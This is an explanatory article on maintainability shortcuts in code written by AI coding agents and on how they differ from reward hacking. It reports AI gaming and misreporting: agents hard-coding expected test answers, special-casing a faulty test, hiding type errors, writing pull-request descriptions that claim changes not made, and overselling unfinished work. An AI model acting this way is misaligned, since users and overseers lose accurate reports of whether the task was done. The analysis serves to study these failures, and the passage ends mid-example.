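# Shortcuts in AI-written code: working code versus maintainable code

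## Working code and maintainable code: what the terms mean

A coding agent is a language model that can read a repository (a software project's files and the record of their past changes), edit those files and run commands until it has finished a programming task. Developers mostly judge the result by whether it is working code, meaning that the program builds, does what was requested and passes its tests. Maintainable code must also be possible for someone to understand, correct and extend later with reasonable effort and risk. An agent can write working code that isn't maintainable, for instance by pasting in a second copy of a function instead of calling the existing one. Such duplication is a shortcut, a way of finishing the task that passes the current checks but leaves extra work or risk for later changes.

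### From a request to a patch

The agent starts with a request in ordinary language. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex handles it. The software around the model sends it the request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The software runs the command, adds the output to the text the model has received so far, and queries the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times before the model sends its final message. The main product is usually the edited code on the user's machine, and the final message only reports on it.

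Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists six likely steps for the request "fix the failing tests": run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The final test run is the agent's main evidence that it has finished, and nobody else has to confirm it at that point. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, such a loop stops when the model judges the task complete or needs more context.

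The person who made the request then has a patch, a set of changes to the code. On a shared project, they would normally submit it as a pull request, asking the maintainers to accept it into the main code.

### What the automatic checks can establish

A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can run, and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A type checker looks for operations that do not fit the kind of data they receive. In an example from the documentation of mypy, a type checker for Python, a program reads the user's favourite number as text and tries to add 1 to it. Python alone would fail only when it reached that line, but mypy reports the error without running the program. Some errors are harder to catch before the program runs. Xavier Leroy, a programming-language researcher, contrasts arithmetic on true-or-false values, which a compiler catches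 at once, with a request for an item beyond the end of a list, which a check may catch only while the program runs. Neither a compiler nor a type checker can detect that code gives a 10% discount when the shop intended 15%, because both are valid numbers.

Programmers write tests to check whether code works. A test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the programmer expected, and a test suite is a project's collection of tests. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. At some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying every possible pair would take more than 10,000 years, so a tester can only try a sample. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but never prove that none remain. This is slightly too strong because, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the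 absence* points out, a test does settle whether the code works for the inputs it tries, and a function with few possible inputs can be tested on all of them.

### How benchmarks grade a patch

The most influential way of scoring coding agents uses test suites. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark *SWE-bench* from the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They began with about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue (a bug report or a feature request), and that also changed the project's tests. For each one, they added the new tests to the old code and ran them, then applied the rest of the human developer's change and ran the tests again. They kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

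The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It does not receive the tests that came with the fix, which is why people call them hidden tests. When it has produced a patch, the grader applies the patch to the old code and runs tests of two sorts:

- Fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. They check whether the patch has dealt with the issue.
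- Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after. They check that the patch has not broken anything that used to work.

Patches get no partial credit. One that fixes the bug but breaks an older test scores zero, the same as no patch, as *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains. Jimenez and colleagues report a median of 51 tests per task for earlier behaviour. Only 40% of the tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests, so in the other 60% a single test decides whether the patch has solved the issue.

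The grader never compares the agent's patch with the human one. Jimenez and colleagues count this as a strength, since a model may find a solution that the original developer did not think of, and they are right when the goal is to measure whether code works. But it also means the grade does not depend on how the patch is built. A fix that reuses an existing function scores the same as one that pastes in forty lines from another file, if both behave the same under the tests.

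Claude 2, the best model in the original 2023 experiments, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Many later evaluations use SWE-bench Verified, which *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes as a subset of 500 tasks that people selected for clearer problem statements and more reliable tests. These tests also have flaws. By February 2026, OpenAI was arguing, in a post that *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites, that even this subset no longer measured the coding ability of the strongest models. The grading method remains in use beyond this benchmark.

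Developers of coding models use similar checks in training. In reinforcement learning a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. A test run makes a convenient score because it needs no human judge. Tasks that come with tests are also cheap to produce: *SWE-Factory* (2025) presents an automatic pipeline that builds them for training and for benchmarks alike, and with the model GPT-4.1-mini it turned 671 GitHub issues into 269 valid tasks at an average of 4.5 cents each. If the tests are the whole score, two patches that pass them earn the same reward, whatever state they leave the code in. (A model can also learn to collect the reward without doing the task as intended, which is reward hacking.)

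### A discount in two places

An invented example shows what such a score leaves out. A shop asks a coding agent to take 10% off every order. The checkout code needs the rule to charge the customer's card, and the invoice code needs it to print the bill. The agent writes the rule out in both places:

```python
# checkout.py
def amount_to_charge(total):
    return total - total * 10 / 100

# invoice.py
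def amount_on_invoice(total):
    return total - total * 10 / 100
```

It could instead have written the rule once and had both parts of the program call it:

```python
# pricing.py
def discounted(total):
    return total - total * 10 / 100

# checkout.py
def amount_to_charge(total):
    return discounted(total)

# invoice.py
def amount_on_invoice(total):
    return discounted(total)
```

The test suite has one test for the checkout and one for the invoice, and each checks that a 200-dollar order comes to 180 dollars. Both versions pass, and a type checker reports no errors in either.

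Some months later the shop raises the discount to 15%. In the first version, someone finds the rule in the checkout code, changes the 10 to 15, and updates the checkout test to expect 170. They don't know about the other copy, so the shop now charges the customer 170 dollars and sends an invoice for 180. All the tests still pass, because the invoice test expects 180 and the invoice code still produces it. In the second version, the same person changes one number in the pricing code, and the charge and the invoice both come to 170. If they forget to update the invoice test, it fails, and they can see from the failure that the change also affected the invoice.

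Programmers call the repeated line in the first version a code clone, meaning code that exactly or nearly duplicates other code. Turning the first version into the second would be refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does.

On the day the discount went live, the two versions gave the same answer for every possible order, so no test of their behaviour could have told them apart. Maintainability is hard to judge mainly because tests check what the code does now, while maintainability concerns changes that nobody has requested yet. An evaluator can instead examine the text of the code, as static metrics do, or observe what happens when someone tries to change it. Both methods involve a guess about which changes will be needed. If the shop had decided to run a promotion at the checkout only and leave invoices to business customers alone, the version with the shared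 function would have been harder to change, because the developer would have had to split that function.

### What maintainability includes

The international standard on software quality, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), divides product quality into nine characteristics. The closest to "working" is functional suitability, which covers whether the software provides the functions its users need and gives accurate results. Maintainability is a separate characteristic with five parts. The full text, which the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) has published as an Indian standard, defines it as how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify the product to correct it, improve it or adapt it to new requirements.

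| Part | In plain words | In the discount example |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity | A change to one component has little effect on the others | With the rule in its own file, the checkout and invoice code can stay as they are when the rate changes |
| Reusability | A component can serve in other systems, or help to build other things | A new refunds page can call the shared function; without one, it needs a third copy |
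| Analysability | A maintainer can work out what a change will affect, why something fails, or which parts to edit | With copies, the maintainer has to search the whole codebase to learn how many there are |
| Modifiability | A maintainer can make the change without adding defects or lowering quality | Editing one copy and missing the other adds a defect |
| Testability | Someone can design and run a practical test of whether the code meets a requirement | One test of the shared function covers the rule; copies need a test each, all kept in step |

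In the same document's table of whom each characteristic affects, maintainability is the only one of the nine with no significant influence on the software's primary users. A slow or insecure program affects them directly, but tangled code affects them only through its effect on the people who maintain it. The phrase "intended maintainers" also matters, because code that its original team changes easily may be hard for a newcomer to change.

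The standard does not set a threshold for maintainability. arc42's *Maintainable*, a guide for software architects, describes maintainability as "economical and predictable change" and advises a project to decide first which kinds of change it expects and how much work each should take. One sample requirement is that developers can add a new type of record within five days by changing no more than three modules. A team can check requirements like this, but only for the changes it listed.

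### Technical debt, and when to take it on

Programmers usually discuss poor maintainability as technical debt, the extra work that later results from choosing an expedient solution now. The metaphor is Ward Cunningham's. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), a report on building software for managing cash investments, he compared shipping first-time code to borrowing. The code may work and satisfy the customer completely, but every minute that programmers later spend on code that is not quite right counts as interest, and a large enough debt can bring an engineering organisation to a standstill.

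In *Technical Debt* (2019), Martin Fowler gives the example of a feature that would take four days to add to a well-structured program but takes six in a confusing one. The two extra days are the interest on the debt. Cleaning up the structure would take five days, so for a single feature, cleaning up first takes nine days instead of six. For three such features, it takes 17 days instead of 18. Fowler admits that this calculation is hard to do in practice, because nobody can measure these times objectively and the estimates are poor. He also notes that the metaphor is imperfect, because a bank charges interest as time passes, while bad code slows developers only when they have to work on it.

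A shortcut can be the right choice. If a script renames a few thousand files once and its author then deletes it, nobody will need to change it later, so time spent improving its structure is wasted. *What is technical debt* (2015), by 18F, a digital-services team in the US government, describes a company that builds a feature quickly to find out whether customers want it. If they don't, the company removes the feature, and the debt goes with it. If they do, the developers finish the work properly, using what they learned from the trial.

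Cunningham also thought a little debt was useful, as long as the team promptly rewrote the code to remove it. Fowler is more wary of using debt as an excuse for haste. He thinks poor structure starts to slow a team down within weeks, so teams that cut corners to meet a deadline often deliver later than they would have otherwise.

In an earlier post, *Technical Debt Quadrant* (2009), Fowler separated debt that a team takes on deliberately from debt it does not know it has. Coding agents make that distinction awkward to apply. A developer who copies the discount rule to meet a deadline knows there are two copies and can make a note to merge them, but one who accepts the same code from an agent because the tests pass may not know about the second copy. The agent may have been given only a request for 10% off, with no indication of whether the code has to last a week or ten years.

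## The forms shortcuts take in generated code

The duplicated discount rule is one form of shortcut. Developers and researchers who have read agents' code closely describe four others: adding branches to an already long function, silencing a checker, working around a fault instead of fixing it, and leaving out part of the work. The forms overlap, and one patch can contain several.

Much of the evidence consists of single cases, which can show exactly what an agent wrote and why it will be hard to change, but not how often agents write such code. Researchers have measured the frequency of only some of these forms.

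### Copying instead of reusing

The discount example repeated a single line, but agents also copy whole functions and classes when they could have adapted the original to serve both purposes. Orlanski's *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* traces one instance step by step from SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which an agent has to extend its own program through a series of specifications called checkpoints. Orlanski ran four models on 20 problems, and the benchmark has since grown to 36 (*SlopCodeBench*, 2026).

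In the problem circuit_eval, the agent writes a program that evaluates digital circuits. At checkpoint 3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a function called parse_literal to read numbers in circuit notation, such as `4'b1010` for a four-bit binary number. At checkpoint 4 the program also had to handle bits of unknown value, which the notation marks with an X. The agent made a near-identical copy of the function and changed the copy to accept X. In outline:

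```python
# checkpoint 3: every bit is 0 or 1
def parse_literal(text, for_input=False):
    ...                            # 65 lines in all
    return value, width

# checkpoint 4: a bit may also be X
def parse_3val_literal(text):
    ...                            # 75 lines, mostly the same ones
    return value, x_mask, width
```

Orlanski suggests that a single function with an option to allow X would have saved more than 60 lines. The change would have been slightly more complicated than that, because the original returns two numbers and the copy returns three, and the original can also raise a different kind of error. It would still have been a small job, since the original could have called the new function and rejected any result containing an X.

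The agent did the same with the class that evaluates the circuit. It left the 150-line original in place and added a 193-line version for unknown values. The setup code and main method in the two versions differ only in the type of data they hold. Over the eight checkpoints, the single-file program grew from 627 to 5,204 lines. From checkpoint 4 to the end, the agent left the two parsing functions separate and unchanged. If the notation gains another way of writing numbers, a maintainer will have to add it to both functions.

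Orlanski prompted the agents only to solve each problem, not to keep the code tidy. Other models besides Opus 4.5 also duplicated code. Nearly 25% of the code from GLM-4.7 was duplicated, and even GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which did best, had about 9%.

Those figures have no human baseline, but Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide one for a single project in *More Code, Less Reuse*. They reasoned that models often repeat existing logic under new names and in a different arrangement, which a text search would miss. They therefore used a model to convert each function into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for functions that do similar things. For every pull request, they compared each new function with all the functions already in the project and recorded the highest similarity. Across 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python project, this score averaged 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for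 people.

The gap is large, but Huang and colleagues do not explain how they scored pull requests that add no functions. If they scored them as zero, part of the gap could arise because agents add functions more often.

An agent may also duplicate code because it has not found the original. *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), a Thoughtworks developer's account of several months with the assistants Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, describes a case in which the assistant built a user interface component that the project already had.

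### Piling branches into one function

When a program has to handle a new case of something it already does, the quickest way is to add another `if` to the function that handles the existing cases. After several such additions, the function is long, and a developer has to understand most of it before changing any part.

Orlanski's worst example is a tool that searches source code according to a list of rules. At first, a rule could look for an exact piece of text or for a regular expression, which is a formula describing a family of texts. Checkpoint 3 added rules that match the grammatical structure of the code. GPT-5.2-Codex put all of this into one function, find_matches, which came to more than 140 lines:

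```python
def find_matches(text, rules):
    for rule in rules:
        if rule["kind"] == "exact":
            ...        # search, then build a match record
        elif rule["kind"] == "regex":
            ...        # search, then build a match record
    for rule in [r for r in rules if r["kind"] == "pattern"]:
        if is_sequence(rule):
            ...        # search, then build a match record
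        else:
            ...        # search, then build a match record
```

The function goes through the rules twice and builds the record of a match (which rule matched, where, and what text) in four separate places. If the record needs another field, someone has to add it in all four. Orlanski would have given each kind of rule its own search code and kept the shared function to a short loop:

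```python
def find_matches(text, rules, language):
    for rule in rules:
        if language in rule.languages:
            yield from rule.search(text)
```

A fourth kind of rule would then need no change to this function at all.

Two other models did better on the same step. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max kept the old function for text rules, made it skip the new kind of rule, and handled that kind in its own path in the main program. This kept the search code separate, but the code that handles matches was still spread over four places. Opus 4.5 added a single branch that passes the work to a separate class of about 300 lines. Orlanski calls that structure correct but the connection careless, because the branch copies four fields out of each result to add a fifth and builds a new matcher for every rule on every file. Opus 4.5 is also the model that copied parse_literal, so neither case is strong evidence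 of which model writes better code in general.

Orlanski accepts that a plain chain of `if` statements would be defensible here, since the tool is unlikely to need more than five kinds of rule. But the four copies of the record-building code are harder to defend, because they make even a small change easy to get wrong.

### Silencing the checker

When a type checker or a linter (a program that flags suspicious or untidy code) reports an error, an agent can correct the code or suppress the report. Nearly all such tools allow suppression. In Python, a developer can add the comment `# type: ignore` or `# noqa` to the end of a line; in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking, the equivalents include `@ts-ignore` and `eslint-disable`. thai-lint's *Lazy Ignores Linter* searches for these comments and requires a written reason for each, so that AI assistants cannot add them unnoticed.

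TypeScript also lets a programmer overrule the type checker inside an expression. Suppose the shop's orders may or may not have a coupon:

```typescript
order.coupon.rate            // error: coupon may be missing
order.coupon!.rate           // no error: "!" asserts that it is there
(order as any).coupon.rate   // no error: "any" turns checking off
```

All three lines give the right answer for an order with a coupon and crash on an order without one. Only the first triggers a warning in advance. The version with `any` is the riskiest because it also stops the checker from detecting misspelt field names.

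Lee, Hassan and Hindle (2026), in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, counted these constructs in TypeScript pull requests that dealt with types. Five agents (Claude Code, Cursor, Devin, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex) wrote 545 of the pull requests, and people wrote 269. The agents' pull requests added `any` 2.16 times on average, nine times the human average of 0.24. They also contained more non-null assertions (`!`).

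A minority of pull requests with many uses of `any` could account for much of the ninefold gap, since the reported effect size implies a standard deviation of about six. Lee and colleagues counted uses per pull request, not per line, and their agents used more of every advanced type feature, including the safe ones, so the agents' changes may have been larger or done more with types. The agents also differed from one another. Cursor added about two and a half uses of `any` for each one it removed, while Copilot removed more than it added.

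A catch-all exception handler silences errors that appear while the program runs. When a piece of Python code cannot do its job, it raises an exception, which stops the program unless some other code handles it. A careful handler names the exceptions it expects. A catch-all handler accepts every kind:

```python
try:
    metadata = read_metadata(path)
except:
    pass
```

If the file is missing or damaged, or if the programmer has misspelt the function's name, this program continues without the data and gives no message. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) documents a case in which Claude Code wrote such a handler into ArchiveBox, a popular open-source project, where it was fixed within hours.

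Liu and colleagues ran automatic code checkers on 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) marked as the work of one of five AI assistants. Overly broad exception handling was the most common problem the commits introduced, accounting for 41,374 of 484,366 problems. The pattern is therefore common in AI-written code, but they did not check human commits the same way, so the count doesn't show whether people write it less often.

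*AIRA* (2026) inspected 300 AI-written and 300 human-written files and found 61 exception-handling failures in the AI-written files and 43 in the human-written ones. A single file can skew the results in samples of this size. Of the 32 most serious findings of all kinds in the human-written TypeScript files, 22 came from one file. An agent may also add a broad exception handler as a precaution, when there is no known error to hide.

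Suppressing a warning is a shortcut if the warning is right, but it can be the correct response to a checker's false alarm. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) presents an agent that first decides whether a warning is genuine and suppresses only false alarms. The agent is instructed to prefer a comment that affects one line to an annotation on a whole class, because the annotation would also hide warnings about code added to the class later. *Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (2025) shows that human developers also suppress warnings in all three languages it examined, Python, Java and JavaScript.

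### Working around a fault

Every request gives reason to change some part of the codebase, which is its scope. An agent that runs into an error may get past it by changing something outside that scope, such as a setting that the whole team shares. Or it may stay close to the task but patch the place where the error appears, when the fault lies somewhere else. An invented example of the second kind:

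```python
# pricing.py: gives None instead of 0 for an order with no items
def order_total(prices):
    if prices:
        return sum(prices)

# invoice.py: the workaround
total = order_total(prices) or 0
```

The invoice no longer crashes on an empty order. The checkout calls the same function and still crashes, as will the next feature that needs an order's total. A fix in the pricing file would have been just as short and would have covered all of them.

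*The role of developer skills in agentic coding* describes two real cases involving Docker, a tool that packages a program together with everything it needs to run. In one, the packaging step ran out of memory, and the assistant raised the memory limit without asking why the step needed so much. In the other, the assistant blamed a failure on the processor-type settings and changed them, but the actual cause was that the project copied in libraries built for a different processor. The developer recognised the problem from experience and stopped the assistant.

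Raising a memory limit can be the right fix if the program really needs the memory. In the first case, the assistant had not established that it did, and the error message didn't show it either. As *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* points out, such a fix postpones the underlying problem until other team members run into it, and they will have to investigate without knowing what led to the change. A workaround is also reasonable when the fault is in somebody else's library and the team cannot correct it there.

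Agents also make unnecessary edits when there is no error to get past. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a controlled study on ten open-source projects, agents asked to review a defect-free change usually edited the code anyway. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) detects such edits by removing parts of a patch and checking whether the task needed them. An unnecessary edit gives reviewers more to read, but it is a workaround only if it hides a fault.

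### Leaving part of the work out

The first widespread complaint about "lazy" models concerned missing code. In late 2023, users of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo found that it would often write out part of a file and put a comment where the rest belonged:

```python
def finish_order(order):
    order.total = discounted(order.total)
    # ... existing code for shipping and tax ...
    return order
```

A person reading this in a chat window could fill the gap by hand, but a tool that saved the reply over the original function would delete the shipping and tax code.

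*Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a benchmark for the habit of leaving placeholder comments in place of code. It was built for Aider, a tool that lets a model edit files. In each of 89 large files from popular Python projects, the model had to move one method out of its class and make it a separate function. An automatic check compared the size of the new function with that of the old method, so a model that had replaced the contents with a comment would fail. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the tasks and left placeholder comments in 12 of the 89.

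Aider then asked for changes in the format that programmers' tools use to list the lines to remove and add. The score rose from 20% to 61%, a gain of about 36 tasks, and the number of tasks with placeholders fell by 8, to 4. The title credits the new format with a threefold cut in laziness, which is fair for the placeholders. But the drop in placeholders was too small to explain most of the gain in score, which must have come from other improvements. Aider also tried remedies circulating among users, such as telling the model that the user had no hands or would pay a $2,000 tip, but these lowered the score.

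Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* found that the next version was worse, and Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) found that the April model was more likely to leave placeholders than either of the earlier previews.

Present-day agents have less reason to write "rest of code here", because they can edit a few lines of a file and leave the others alone. Omissions now tend to involve whole features. Jacob Sansbury, whose company runs the online game Spawn, had GPT-6 Astra apply the fixes from a security review. By his account, quoted in Willison (2026), the model switched off all the insecure features and left a note to turn them on again later. Everything stopped working, so the problem was obvious. Smaller deletions are easier to overlook, and *Fixed or Deleted?* treats them as a distinct kind of failure. It planted defects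 in pull requests and recorded how often an agent removed a defect by deleting a file that the pull request had added.

An agent's description of its work may not mention the gap. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found descriptions that seriously misrepresented the code in 1.7% of the pull requests it covered. The most common mismatch, at 45.4%, was a description claiming changes the agent had not made.

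Complaints that models give up early returned in 2026, this time about Claude Code. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, analysed more than 6,800 of her company's sessions with the tool. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, she counted how often the tool broke a rule against stopping early, avoiding responsibility or asking for needless permission. The count rose from zero in early March to about ten a day. Fortune (2026) reported that some heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions.

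Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the decline to three product changes, all of which the company had dealt with by 20 April. According to Willison (2026), one change was meant to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug made it keep doing so at every later step, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. The models had not changed. A user who sees an agent give up cannot tell from that alone whether the model or the software around it is the cause.

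GPT-4 Turbo was called lazy because it wrote too little code. Orlanski later applied the word to nearly the opposite behaviour, that of coding agents that wrote thousands of lines without reorganising them. Both uses describe the output, not effort or motive. The engineer Bryan Cantrill, quoted in Willison (2026), objects that language models are not lazy enough. People have limited time, so they look for simple designs that will save them work later. Writing code takes a model no effort, and Cantrill expects an unsupervised one to make a system larger without making it better. The 5,204-line circuit program fits both Cantrill's description and Orlanski's.

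### Several forms at once: GitLab support in CCMenu

*Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) describes more fully how shortcuts arise during ordinary work. Doernenburg wanted to add GitLab support to CCMenu, a Mac application that shows in the menu bar whether a project's latest automatic builds have succeeded. CCMenu could already fetch this information from GitHub, a similar service. He tried the task twice, first with the editor Windsurf and the model Claude Sonnet 3.5, and some months later with Claude Code and Sonnet 4.5.

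He began by asking for GitLab versions of the three files that deal with GitHub. The result compiled and looked sound. It even accounted for differences between the two services, such as GitLab calling a repository a project.

The new GitLab functions mistakenly required a token, a string of characters that identifies the user, although GitHub and GitLab both accept requests without one. In Swift, the language CCMenu is written in, a `String` always has a value and a `String?` may have none. The GitHub functions use `String?` for the token wherever a request can do without one, but the GitLab functions all used `String`. The mistake did not show yet, and the code still compiled, because these functions only passed the token to a shared function that takes a `String?`, and Swift accepts a `String` there.

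The error surfaced at the next step, when the agent wrote the screen for choosing a GitLab project and passed one of the functions a token that might be missing, which Swift does not allow. Doernenburg pasted the compiler's message into Windsurf and got a fix that worked:

```swift
// the declaration from the first step
func requestForGroupProjects(group: String, token: String)

// Windsurf's fix, at the place of the call
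requestForGroupProjects(group: name, token: apiToken ?? "")

// the fix Doernenburg wanted, in the declaration
func requestForGroupProjects(group: String, token: String?)
```

The `?? ""` in the middle version supplies an empty text when there is no token. The program compiles, and requests for public projects go through. But CCMenu now represents a missing token as "nothing" in the GitHub code and as an empty text in the GitLab code. A developer who later checks whether the user has signed in has to know about both, and every further call to a GitLab function needs the same addition. The proper fix was to add one question mark to the declaration, but Windsurf changed the call, which was where the compiler's message pointed.

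The agent also repeated the logic for building web addresses in several places instead of using the project's existing functions. Some of the copies lacked an option that lets developers point the program at a different server for testing. The agent proposed a cache (a store of earlier results) that the program did not need, and wrote complicated code for an overlap between users and organisations that exists on GitHub but not on GitLab. It dropped that code only after Doernenburg disputed it at some length, using the documentation.

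He writes that the generated code did what he asked in every case. He noticed the problems because he knew the codebase and read each change, whereas a developer who only ran the program would have had little reason to look for them.

Doernenburg calls his report an anecdote, not a study, though he believes the patterns are general. It covers one feature in one application, in a language less common than Python or JavaScript, and newer models have since replaced both models he used. Across his two attempts, Sonnet 4.5 needed less prompting and rework than Sonnet 3.5. He still did not consider its code high quality, but he now uses Claude Code regularly.

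## How shortcuts differ from reward hacking

Doernenburg's agents got the GitLab feature working but left CCMenu harder to maintain. An agent can also get its code past the tests without doing the task, which is reward hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, defines this as maximising reward in a way that "technically satisfies the rules of the task, but violates the intended purpose". Its two programming examples are hard-coding, where the program outputs the values that the tests expect, and special-casing, where the solution caters to the tested cases and is not general enough.

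An agent could hack the shop's 10% discount like this:

```python
def discounted(total):
    if total == 200:
        return 180
    return total
```

The shop's tests try only a 200-dollar order, so they pass. A customer who orders 300 dollars' worth of goods pays the full price.

Anthropic asked several models to write a function that computes integrals (areas under curves), and planted a wrong expected value in the last of the four tests. The correct answer was about 0.8427, but the test required 0.1526, so no correct function could pass. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a correct function, failed that test, and then wrote the expected answers to all four tests into the code. Opus 4 added a special case for the faulty test alone, which multiplied the correct result by a factor that produced the wrong value. Anyone who later uses either program to compute that integral will get the wrong answer.

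### Two questions that separate them

Two questions tell a hack from a shortcut:

- Would the code still do the requested task on inputs that the tests missed?
- Did it pass because of a flaw in the check, and not because it did the work?

The hard-coded discount is wrong for a 300-dollar order and passed only because the tests cover a single amount, which makes it reward hacking. The duplicated discount rule gives the right price for every order and would pass any number of further tests, so it is only a shortcut.

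An honest bug is neither a shortcut nor reward hacking. Suppose the discount function works for ordinary orders but rounds very large ones incorrectly. Like reward-hacking code, it fails on inputs that the tests missed, but it passed the tests by calculating the discount. The gap in the tests let the bug go unnoticed, but the code didn't rely on that gap to pass.

Reward hacking can also leave a program working correctly for its users. In another of Anthropic's transcripts, a test expected a program to reject the version number 2.3.4.5, which was valid. Opus 4 wrote code that looked up which function was calling it and raised an error only when the caller was that test, so real users could still enter 2.3.4.5. Anthropic classes this as reward hacking, which seems right, since the extra code's only purpose is to pass the test. The special case also makes the program harder to maintain, because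 the next developer has to work out why a validation routine looks for the name of a test.

### Hard cases

The forms of shortcut in generated code do not all fall on the same side of the line:

| Case | Does the code do the task on inputs the tests missed? | Did it pass because of a flaw in the check? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hard-coded answer | No | Yes, the tests try too few inputs | Reward hacking |
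| A deleted failing test | No, if the test was right | Yes, the agent was able to remove the check | Reward hacking, unless the request made the test obsolete |
| A duplicated function | Yes | No | Shortcut |
| A `# type: ignore` comment | Yes, if the warning was a false alarm | Only if passing the type checker was part of the task | Depends on the request |
| A catch-all handler that hides a real error | Not when the error occurs | Yes, if the tests check only that the program keeps running | Depends on the request |
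| A fix at only the call site that the test exercises | At that call, but not at the others | Yes, if the request covered the other calls | Depends on the request |

If a user asks an agent to fix a project's type errors and the agent adds a comment that hides a real error from the type checker, that is reward hacking, because the error no longer gets reported but hasn't been fixed. The same comment is at worst a shortcut if the user asked for a new feature and the feature works.

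The catch-all handler works the same way. If a user wants a program to read the metadata in a set of files, code that silently continues without it doesn't do what they want. Another user may want the import to continue whatever happens. The handler does that, but it is still a shortcut because it also hides errors nobody meant to ignore.

Suppose an invoice and a checkout call the same function and both crash on an empty order, and an agent changes only the invoice code. This satisfies a request to "stop the invoice crashing" but not a request to "make empty orders work", since the checkout still crashes. Even when the change doesn't satisfy the request, an outside reader may be unable to tell a hack from an incomplete fix. The agent may have stopped at the invoice because only the invoice had a test, or because it never found the other call.

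Anthropic found the same ambiguity outside programming. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the AI commentator Zvi quotes its account of a customer-service test in which the model got around a policy in a way the test's designers had not foreseen. The benchmark scored this as a failure. Anthropic praised it as creative problem solving but conceded that such a workaround could count as reward hacking in other contexts. When the policy made clear that it was intended to rule out every route, the model stopped looking for one. The wording of a request can therefore settle whether a workaround is acceptable when the finished work does not.

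### The argument for a wider definition

Some shortcuts, then, are also hacks. A bolder claim is that all maintainability shortcuts are, including the plain duplicated function. The argument runs as follows:

1. People who ask for code in a project they intend to keep want code they can maintain, even if they do not say so.
2. Training rewards a patch for passing its tests, and the tests do not register maintainability.
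3. A model that takes a shortcut therefore collects the full reward without supplying the maintainability that the user wanted.
4. Collecting the reward while defeating the purpose of the task is what "reward hacking" means.
5. So taking such a shortcut is reward hacking.

Some published definitions of reward hacking are broad enough to include shortcuts like this. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses "specification gaming", a near-synonym of reward hacking, for any action that developers or users did not intend and that scores highly on an evaluation. NIST, the US standards agency, describes reward hacking as models converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. A pasted-in function meets both descriptions if the user would have wanted the agent to reuse the original.

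The agent broke no instruction, but its code could still be a hack, because unstated wishes can count. The plain version of Anthropic's integral task requested only the function and didn't forbid special cases. Writing the tests' answers into the code was still clearly a hack, since a function for computing integrals has to compute them. Other unstated wishes follow less plainly from the request. For example, a request for a 10% discount doesn't specify how the code should be organised.

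The agent did not tamper with a check, but hard-coding doesn't either, because it leaves the test file unchanged. Tampering therefore cannot be what separates shortcuts from reward hacking.

A better objection is that testing a second order amount would expose the hard-coded discount, while no further test of behaviour would expose the duplicated function. Defenders of the wide definition can correctly reply that the check still has a gap, because it measures only one of the two properties the user wanted, and that a program that searches for repeated code would close it. But the two cases still differ, because that program would measure a new property, while another order amount only tests the same property more thoroughly.

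Finally, people write duplicated code too, and did so long before language models existed. This proves little on its own, since people also game the targets their employers set. But models learn from code that people wrote, which weakens the third premise as an explanation of where the habit came from. A duplicated function in a patch is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned to chase reward.

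Anyone who adopts the wide definition can accept the conclusion, but "reward hacking" then covers almost every patch that passes its tests and could have been built better, including many that an experienced developer would submit under a deadline. The narrow definition limits the term to cases where passing the tests misleads people about whether the task is done.

### Models that oversell unfinished work

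In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described behaviour close to the boundary between shortcuts and reward hacking. He reported that AI models, mostly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On very hard tasks they also cheated without making this clear. On some kinds of task, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

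His most detailed programming example is a refactoring. He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a codebase to asynchronous code, which can start other work while it waits for a slow operation, and to let the user interrupt it at various points. In outline, with invented names, the result looked like this:

```python
def fetch_results(job):              # the old version, still in use
    ...

async def fetch_results_async(job):  # the new version, which nothing calls
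    ...
```

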